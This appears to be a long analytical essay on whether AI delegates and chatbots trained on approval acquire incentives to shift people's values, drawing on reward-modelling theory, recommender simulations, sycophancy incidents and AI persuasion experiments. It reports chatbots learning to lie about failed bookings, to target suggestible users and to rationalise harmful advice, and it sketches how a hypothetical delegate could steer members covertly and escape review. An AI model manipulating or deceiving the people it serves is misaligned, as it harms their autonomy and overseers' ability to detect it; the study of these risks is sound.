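At each step of the model, the world is in some state s and a person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The AI takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each new s and each new θ. Every θ has its own reward function, so a person can score the same event differently at different times.

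In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. No course of action is best by both sets of values, so we have to choose between present Bob's judgement and converted Bob's before we can say what the AI should do.

To judge whether the AI influenced Bob, Carroll and colleagues compare its behavior with an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Bob's values then follow some path θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and the probability distribution over these paths is called *natural evolution*. The AI influences Bob if its behavior leads to a different distribution. A way of scoring the AI creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy with the highest score influences him.

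Influence in this sense is much broader than steering, because it also includes accidental side effects and honest information, which changes beliefs and so changes θ. In the river community, if inaction means never signing a deal, all 17 points that the deal and the delegate added count as influence. If inaction means signing and then staying silent, only the 11 points from information and steering count.

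The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues expect it to extend easily to a group's combined preferences. It also represents everything about a person with a single θ. Kanwal and Tran prefer to treat preferences as layers that keep changing and that interactions reshape from time to time. A member could grow fond of the reservoir and stay just as committed to the old claim, and a single number for "the deal" would hide this.

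### What an approval-seeking delegate would do

Let xₜ stand for what happens in step t, and R(θ, xₜ) for the score that someone with values θ gives it. Over H steps, which is the AI's *horizon*, there are three simple ways to add up the scores:

- **Real-time reward** is the sum of R(θₜ, xₜ). The values people hold at each step judge that step.
- **Final reward** is the sum of R(θ_H, xₜ). The values people hold at the end judge everything.
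- **Initial reward** is the sum of R(θ₀, xₜ). The values people held at the start judge everything.

Recommender systems that learn from clicks receive something close to real-time reward. Training chatbots on human ratings usually looks more like final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them. A review at the end of ten years is also a kind of final reward.

An invented delegate, simpler than the river community's, has a deal that stays in force whatever happens. The deal is worth 2 points a year under members' original values. In year one, the delegate can run a campaign that permanently shifts those values, making the deal worth 4 points a year under the new ones. Members dislike the campaign, which subtracts 5 points once.

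If the delegate leaves members alone for H years, its real-time reward is 2H. If it steers, it gets 2 − 5 = −3 in year one and 4 in each of the remaining H − 1 years, for a total of 4H − 7.

| Horizon | Leaves members alone | Steers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | −3 |
| 2 years | 4 | 1 |
| 3 years | 6 | 5 |
| 4 years | 8 | 9 |
| 10 years | 20 | 33 |

A delegate that seeks real-time approval therefore steers if its horizon is four years or longer. Under final reward, a horizon of three years is enough, because members also judge year one by their shifted values, and steering scores 4H − 5. If members looked back on the campaign as harmless, it would not lower their final judgement, and steering would score higher than not steering even over a single year.

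Theorem 1 generalises the real-time result to cases with no randomness, a finite number of states and two sets of values, where one particular action permanently changes people's values from the original set to the other. In these cases, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence people's values if the horizon is long enough and the AI can get a higher average score per step, over an unlimited future, after the change than it ever could without it.

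This is because shifting people's values takes points off only once, while the benefit recurs every year. A larger deduction only lengthens the horizon at which steering starts to win. If the campaign took off 50 points rather than 5, steering would score 4H − 52 and still win at horizons of 27 years or more.

The theorem assumes that the shift is permanent, but real influence may fade, as Senator Levin's gain in approval seemed to. If the delegate had to repeat the full campaign every year, steering would never be the better choice. If occasional reminders were enough, and they took 1 point a year off the score after the first year, steering would score 3H − 6 and be the better choice at horizons of seven years or more.

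### Are the steered members better off?

Someone could defend the delegate by pointing out that 33 is more than 20. If members really get more out of the deal after the campaign, perhaps the delegate did them a favour.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this comparison depends on two disputed assumptions, that a life goes better when its yearly scores have a higher total and that scores from before and after the change are on the same scale. A member who gives the deal 4 after the campaign may simply have started scoring more generously.

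The scores also depend on what people expect the AI to do with them. If members knew that a high enough later score could justify the campaign, they could rate the campaign at −1,000 to prevent it. Their steered selves could then raise the later scores enough to justify it, and the original members could lower their rating to −10,000. The model has no rule for where this should stop.

### Loyalty to the founding values

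The community might therefore tell the delegate to serve the values members held at the signing and ignore what they come to think later. Under this initial reward, leaving members alone scores 2H and steering them scores 2H − 5, so the delegate has no reason to steer as long as the deal stays in force either way.

But members can usually end a deal. Suppose the delegate's horizon is ten years and that members, left to themselves, would turn against the deal and repeal it at the start of year five. By the founding values, each year with the deal scores 2 points and each year without it scores 0, so repeal would lose 12 points over the remaining six years. The delegate can prevent the repeal with a campaign that subtracts 5 points. Steering scores 15 in total and silence scores 8, so the loyal delegate steers too. It would stay silent only if the repeal were coming in year nine or ten, when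 preventing it would save at most 4 points.

This delegate seeks members' approval only so that it can keep the deal, as the founding values require. A community that wrote its present values into a delegate to protect itself from manipulation could end up with a delegate that manipulates the community's children on its behalf.

Carroll and colleagues call a related problem *reward lock-in*. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants and then optimises for it. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again periodically might not help, because once the system has locked in his values, he may sincerely ask for more of the same.

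Initial reward can also push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI loyal to that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him writing after he came to hate it.

### Eight ways to score the same delegate

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table applies each of them to the ten-year case with repeal, a case they don't discuss. It assumes that from year five, members who have not been through the campaign would rate the deal at −1 a year, and that everyone rates the campaign itself at −5. "Silence" means the delegate signs the deal and then does nothing.

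| Objective | Which values judge the delegate | Silence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those members hold each year | 8 | 33 |
| Final reward | Those members hold at the end | −4 | 35 |
| Initial reward | Those members held at the signing | 8 | 15 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those members would have held each year under silence | 8 | −3 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those members hold each year, with all influence forbidden | 8 | Forbidden |
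| Myopic reward | Those members hold now, looking one year ahead | 2 | −3 |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct: founding, steered or drifted | 8, 16 or −4 | 15, 35 or −15 |
| ParetoUD | All sets that members could come to hold | Allowed | Forbidden |

Four of the eight objectives clearly count against steering here, and a fifth, privileged reward, does too if someone chooses the drifted values as the privileged ones. But Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either permits bad influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything.

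#### Judging by natural evolution

The natural-shifts reward scores the deal by the values members would have developed on their own. In the example, members with those values would turn against the deal in year five, so the delegate gains nothing by keeping it in place.

The result would be different if members' own values still favoured the deal. Suppose members would still give it 2 points a year, but so few would bother to vote in year five that a determined minority could repeal it. The delegate could then save 12 points by using 5 on a campaign to make members passionate about the reservoir. By their unsteered values, the campaign would be a success, even though it left them with different values.

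The views members would develop on their own aren't always worth preserving, either. If members left alone would come to believe a false rumour that the reservoir leaks, that belief becomes part of the standard, and a delegate that corrected it would get no credit for improving their judgement.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. If the delegate re-plans every year and projects how members' values would develop from where they are now, last year's steering becomes part of this year's starting point. Carroll and colleagues find this effect in Bob's case. An AI that re-plans at every step leaves him alone at first, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one.

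#### Forbidding all influence

Constrained real-time reward allows an AI to act only in ways that leave people's values evolving exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, this rules out every action.

A delegate would have the same trouble. The rule would have barred the river community's delegate from publishing the flow records, because publishing them changed opinion. If inaction means not signing, the rule would also have barred the delegate from signing the deal, which changed opinion too. Both actions were part of the delegate's job, so the rule would prevent steering by keeping the delegate from doing that job.

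#### Looking only a short way ahead

A shorter horizon can prevent influence that takes a long time to work, and it can remove the incentive for other influence, as it does for the invented delegate when the horizon is under four years. But it can also leave later harms out of account. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

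If operators judge the delegate on next month's survey, it might therefore flatter its members and show them alarming headlines about the city. Judging it on the next ten years might instead lead it to campaign slowly to change their values. No horizon prevents both problems, and a one-year horizon would also give the delegate little reason to maintain pipes that will fail in year six.

#### Requiring every set of values to agree

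Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the AI may influence people if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of values they could come to hold. Among the courses of action that pass this test, the AI must choose one that can't be made better by some of those values without becoming worse by others.

The test uses the scores in the privileged reward row. Steering scores higher than silence under founding values (15 against 8) and steered values (35 against 16). It scores lower under drifted values (−15 against −4), which rules out the campaign.

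They would also have vetoed the deal. Never signing scores 0 by anyone's values, while signing and then staying silent scores −4 by drifted values, because the deal would run for four years. If inaction means not signing, the delegate has to reject terms that every member welcomes at the time, because members' values might later change so that they object to the deal. A persuasive delegate would face even more vetoes, since it could bring members to hold a wider range of values.

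#### The same numbers with opposite answers

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. They describe an AI personal trainer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants it to keep doing so. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other AI to convert Bob. However, any formula that uses only the structure and the scores must give the same answer in both cases.

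A member's score for the deal could rise from 2 to 4 because the member learned something or because the delegate steered them, so a reviewer has to look at how the change happened, as Elster and Chwang suggested for people.

### Removing the reward for changing values

Developers could remove the benefit that the delegate gets from changing its members' values, instead of choosing the right values to judge by. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose doing this for *delicate* parts of the world, where it is hard to say what one wants and deliberate influence can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example.

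The method starts with a diagram of what affects what. A delegate's action can raise its score directly, for example by getting the city to repair a pipe, or indirectly, by changing members' values and therefore how they vote. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the score as if the indirect route didn't exist. In simplified form, an action a gets the score U(a, Z(ā)), where Z(ā) is how members' values would have developed under some default action ā.

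If silence is the default, the scorer assumes that members will repeal the invented deal in year five whatever the delegate tells them. Silence still scores 8, but the campaign now scores 8 − 5 = 3. This holds for both real-time and initial reward, so with this method neither the approval-seeking delegate nor the loyal one has an incentive to campaign.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path would earn 10, but somebody is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path because its score is calculated as if the person never moves.

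However, if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent will use the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often consider such flexibility an advantage. A delegate with this flexibility could take its members' values as given once they had changed, even if its own mistake had changed them, and negotiate accordingly.

#### Side effects remain

The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where recommenders showed articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. At regular intervals, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders whose users had become easier to predict.

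With path-specific scoring, users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Even recommenders that picked articles at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

A delegate could have similar effects even if operators scored it only on how helpful members find its everyday answers. That score would give it no reason to change anyone's mind about the deal, but its popular remarks about trout could still do so. Carroll and colleagues define incentive to include such side effects because they don't think we can assume the effects are harmless.

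Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the recommenders build loyalty by giving good service. Making an exception for loyalty would be risky with a delegate if some people simply adopt their representative's position, as the experiments with state legislators suggest.

Finally, the calculation requires an estimate of what members would have thought if the delegate had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate beyond a single step. Developers would have to simulate the community or make further assumptions about cause and effect. They could instead fix members' values in the calculation as they were at the signing, but then the delegate would plan as if no repeal could happen and would be badly prepared for one.

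### Recommenders that changed their simulated users

These arguments show what conduct would score well, but not whether training would produce it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied that question with simulated users whose preferences could shift over time. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which made them easier to keep engaged.

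The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender whose score gave equal weight to users' current preferences, initial preferences and "natural" preferences. They estimated natural preferences as those users would have developed if they had received random recommendations.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, combined score |
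|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the highest engagement by driving most users towards the same small range of preferences. Its recommendations were worse than the short-sighted system's when judged by users' initial or natural preferences. Choosing by engagement alone would have meant picking the recommender that changed its users the most. Using the combined score reduced engagement somewhat but gave far better results on the other two measures.

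The simulation shows only what is possible. The researchers built it to reward changing people, and real users have more complicated reasons for changing their minds.

They also tried to estimate these scores without seeing users' true preferences, as a real company would have to. The estimates ranked the ordinary and the combined long-term systems correctly but overrated the ordinary one. Judged by users' initial preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08. A community that relied on such an estimate could underestimate how much its delegate had steered its members.

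### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Later experiments used language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to get good ratings in harmful ways.

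In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers had arranged for those who tried it to enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This second setting is the closest parallel to a delegate, because the chatbot changed what people did and then benefited from how they felt about it.

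The researchers then made only 2% of users in a therapy setting easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. In the river community, 2% is 200 members, and the deal would have fallen 200 votes short without steering. A delegate could save its deal by winning over 200 suggestible opponents, and the other 9,800 members could truthfully report that it had always treated them fairly.

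Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test results but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot began subtly discouraging people from travelling instead of lying to them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

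When the researchers let the chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An investigator who read a delegate's reasoning might likewise find seemingly sincere concern for members' water supply and no mention of the vote.

No real person gave any of these ratings, and the model was small even for 2024. The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more manipulation than training over one or two steps did. So the experiments support the claim that ratings can reward manipulation, but they don't test Theorem 1's prediction about long horizons.

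El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences, including voters. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. This raises a problem for von Weizsäcker's view that influence is acceptable when several influencers compete. A second AI system that argued against the deal would end the delegate's monopoly, but if its developers also trained it to win votes, members might hear two misleading accounts instead of one.

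### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, the same problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

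The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, among other changes. It believes that these changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

The checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A community that trained its delegate on members' satisfaction and then asked members whether they were satisfied would repeat the mistake.

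In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. However, under Theorem 1, a longer horizon also gives other kinds of influence time to bring rewards. Users who had gradually come to depend on the model might report high satisfaction for years.

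Newer data from real users show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be disempowering people, for instance by passing judgement on their partners or writing personal messages for them to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is only a correlation, and some of these users may have been grateful for help. Still, a system trained to raise those ratings would have a reason to produce more such conversations.

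Some developers have become more careful with ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a project to improve chatbots already in public use, which included building models to predict when users will give a thumbs-up. It concludes that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions rewarded flattery. The predictions also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, which would be a problem for a delegate that is supposed to find out what its members value.

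The team still uses the predictions to help rank alternative responses when it selects training examples. This pushes the AI in the same direction as direct optimisation would, though probably less strongly.

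## How far AI conversation moves people's views

A delegate with a reason to steer its members may still be unable to. Two large experiments from 2026 measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions through conversation, and their results appear at first to conflict. In one, chats of about 15 minutes changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders could, while in the other, eight weeks of quiet persuasion hardly changed them.

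### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI model or a person, and nobody told the participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

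The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for a second attempt, after coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

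| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

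Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims.

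The evidence that claims in particular change people's views is only suggestive, because there were just thirteen groups and the restriction changed speed and length together. If claims do have this effect, a delegate wouldn't need special eloquence, because it knows more facts about the deal than anyone else in the community and can choose which thirty to send.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

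Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

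For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and only in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

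The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support. The plausible range for the covert effect is from zero to twice the estimate.

Velez and colleagues explain the gap by noting that persuasion outside a survey has to reach people and then convince them, and the assistant did neither well. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had never come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

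But rarity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers estimate that people who heard the assigned argument moved by 0.068, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but moved no further. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation, because 54 words can't hold much information.

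Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the day before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This is evidence that some of the influence had worn off in everyone else, though these people were not a random group.

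The two experiments had similar results when people listened to the chatbot's case, but they differed in whether people had to listen.

### Which result fits a delegate?

The river community's delegate works mostly through short remarks in conversations about something else, which is close to the covert condition. If members' attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would raise approval from 53% to just over 54%, and the deal would still lapse. The 8 points of steering in the example require a shift of about 0.20, six times as large, and on this evidence eight weeks of remarks about trout would produce far less than that.

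However, a delegate can also persuade members openly, while the assistant had to hide its persuasion. Members expect their negotiator to report on the deal and answer questions. Velez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a chatbot company can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. But a delegate has less need to force anyone, because members facing a vote have a reason to ask about the deal. If, just before the review, every member had one conversation as effective as the open one, approval would rise from 53% to 67%.

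Most members might never ask. Even in the run-up to the 2026 midterms, only 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform were about the elections. But the delegate needs only 2 more points, so it would be enough for one member in six to ask, if those members were as persuadable as the rest.

The effect of years of trust is less clear. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), though the difference could be due to chance. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to move. Someone who had been a member for ten years would probably both trust the delegate and use it often, and these findings don't show which effect would be stronger.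 Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders that were new to their audience, so their results don't answer the question either.

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with a colleague in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. A delegate might be a partial exception, because it could reopen talks with the city, so a member who objects has something to gain from saying so.

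How far views move also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested views on defence spending and found that participants with strongly held views were more likely to resist a chatbot's arguments or even move the other way. A delegate can talk only to members without strong views.

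Even with the restrained covert version, people rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This would worry a company with competitors, but a community usually has only one delegate, so its members usually have no other to switch to.

### How much survives from one period to the next?

Ten years is about 65 eight-week periods. Suppose each period adds a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and a fraction r of the earlier shift survives into the next. After n periods the total shift is 0.034 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), which approaches 0.034/(1 − r) as n grows. This is only an illustration, since nobody has run such an experiment for anywhere near ten years.

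| Fraction surviving (r) | Long-run shift | Shift after ten years | Approval in year ten, starting from 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 96% |

The deal survives if r is above about a third, and the full 8 points of steering require an r of about 0.83. The same remarks could therefore be harmless or overwhelming, depending on a number that the eight-week experiment wasn't designed to measure. (Its authors had planned a later survey but dropped it because the first effect was so small.)

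Early results suggested that AI persuasion might last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the researchers described the change as durable after following them for two months.

Opinions on policy seem to revert faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Warmer feelings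 can fade within days. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested five-minute chats that made Democrats feel better about Republicans, but most of the improvement had disappeared a week later.

Velez and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of r in a side experiment on their own platform. For about a week, the assistant argued to half of the participants that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.06 eight weeks later and 0.03 at the final survey shortly afterwards. This implies that r is about a third or less, which is around the threshold between the river deal surviving and lapsing.

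The ten-month result is more favourable to the delegate. If influence fades at a steady rate, keeping about 14% of it after ten months means keeping 70% every eight weeks (r = 0.7). But the one-month result implies an r below 0.25, and at that rate almost nothing would remain after ten months. The most likely explanation is that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small remainder fades very slowly, in which case no single r describes it well.

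That remainder could matter a lot. If 14% of each period's shift never fades and the rest vanishes before the review, the lasting part would add up to 65 × 0.034 × 0.14, or 0.31 standard deviations, and approval would reach 65%. With steady fading at r = 0.7, approval reaches 57%. Both cases fit the ten-month figure, and no study has followed people long enough to distinguish between them.

The effect may be smaller than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the hundredth remark about the reservoir works as well as the first. In the weekly surveys that Velez and colleagues ran, the covert effect showed no sign of growing, though it may have been too small to detect. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions after hearing AI arguments repeatedly. Research on long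 relationships with AI has barely begun. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of sustained contact with personalised models, had 992 participants ask for advice daily for only five days.

### Do accuracy rules and corrections help?

A community might require its delegate to tell the truth. Costello and colleagues tested such a rule in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. With no requirement to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

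This is encouraging for people worried about lies, but less so for the river community. About 91% of the theories were false, so a model limited to the truth had little evidence to offer, and in 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, it kept 64% of its original effect by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A delegate's position is easier to defend honestly than a conspiracy theory, because the reservoir did hold up in a dry summer, and the remarks in the example could all pass a fact-check.

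Later correction worked well in the same experiments. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, it rebutted the false claims in a second conversation with the same participants. Their belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes and addressed specific falsehoods. A reviewer in year ten would face a decade of true statements and could only supply what the delegate had left out.

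The overshoot also suggests a risk in correcting members' views. A correction is another persuasive conversation, and if opponents of the deal write it, it might push members past the opinion they would have reached with balanced information.

### Opinions and values

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions about a particular policy or claim. A member who decides that the reservoir is more reliable than she thought has changed her opinion of the deal, but she may still care about the upper river as much as before. Values are more general. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) treats them as abstract goals that people rank against each other and use to resolve conflicts in many situations. These rankings normally take years to change.

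If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues believe, then the large effects are probably changes in people's beliefs about a policy's merits. The delegate in the worked example of von Weizsäcker's theory went much further by raising the weight members put on the river from 0.29 to 0.80, and no experiment has shown a change like that.

A few studies have tried to measure deeper changes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings. People who began with harsh judgements averaged 7.5 on a nine-point scale before the conversation, 7.0 just after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't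 noticed its purpose. But the sample was small, and participants rated the same acts they had discussed. Their views on how severely to punish those acts didn't change consistently, so "moral values" may be too broad a term for what changed.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied something closer to values. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one reasoning from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Each version pulled people towards its own way of reasoning. The gap between the groups was at first 0.90 standard deviations on the measure of rule-based thinking and 0.98 on the measure of consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later, it was still 0.53 and 0.73. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some participants may just have remembered the arguments. However, in a second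 experiment, the shift also carried over to participants' judgements of social and political policies.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a dialogue designed to make people more aware that they might be wrong also had an effect that had not detectably faded after 14 days. Two weeks is much shorter than ten years, but these results give no reason to assume that broad dispositions revert faster than opinions do.

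Rahman and colleagues found a shift that faded quickly. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, and let most of them discuss the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Participants who had talked to a model still put more weight on personal interests, relative to obligations to others, than participants who had read a fixed AI-written text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task. If a delegate helped members think through their vote on the day of the review, even a shift this brief would last long enough to affect the vote.

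These studies also suggest that a delegate could steer a member without mentioning the deal. A member who gets used to weighing costs and benefits may care less about an old claim she holds on principle. The delegate could encourage that habit in conversations about gardening or household bills, so searching its messages for the reservoir or the river wouldn't reveal the steering.

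## How to measure whether a delegate moved its members

The people who gave the river community's deal 61% in year ten had lived with it and listened to the delegate for a decade. Computer scientists studying predictions have developed a theory about tests of this kind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate. The rate makes default more likely, and if the customer does default, the bank's prediction looks correct.

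Predictions are *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict. Let θ be a decision rule, such as the bank's formula for setting rates, and D(θ) the population that results from using it. Let L(θ′, D(θ)) be the average loss, such as error size, that a rule θ′ would have on that population.

- θ is **performatively stable** if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′. No other rule does better on the population that θ produced.
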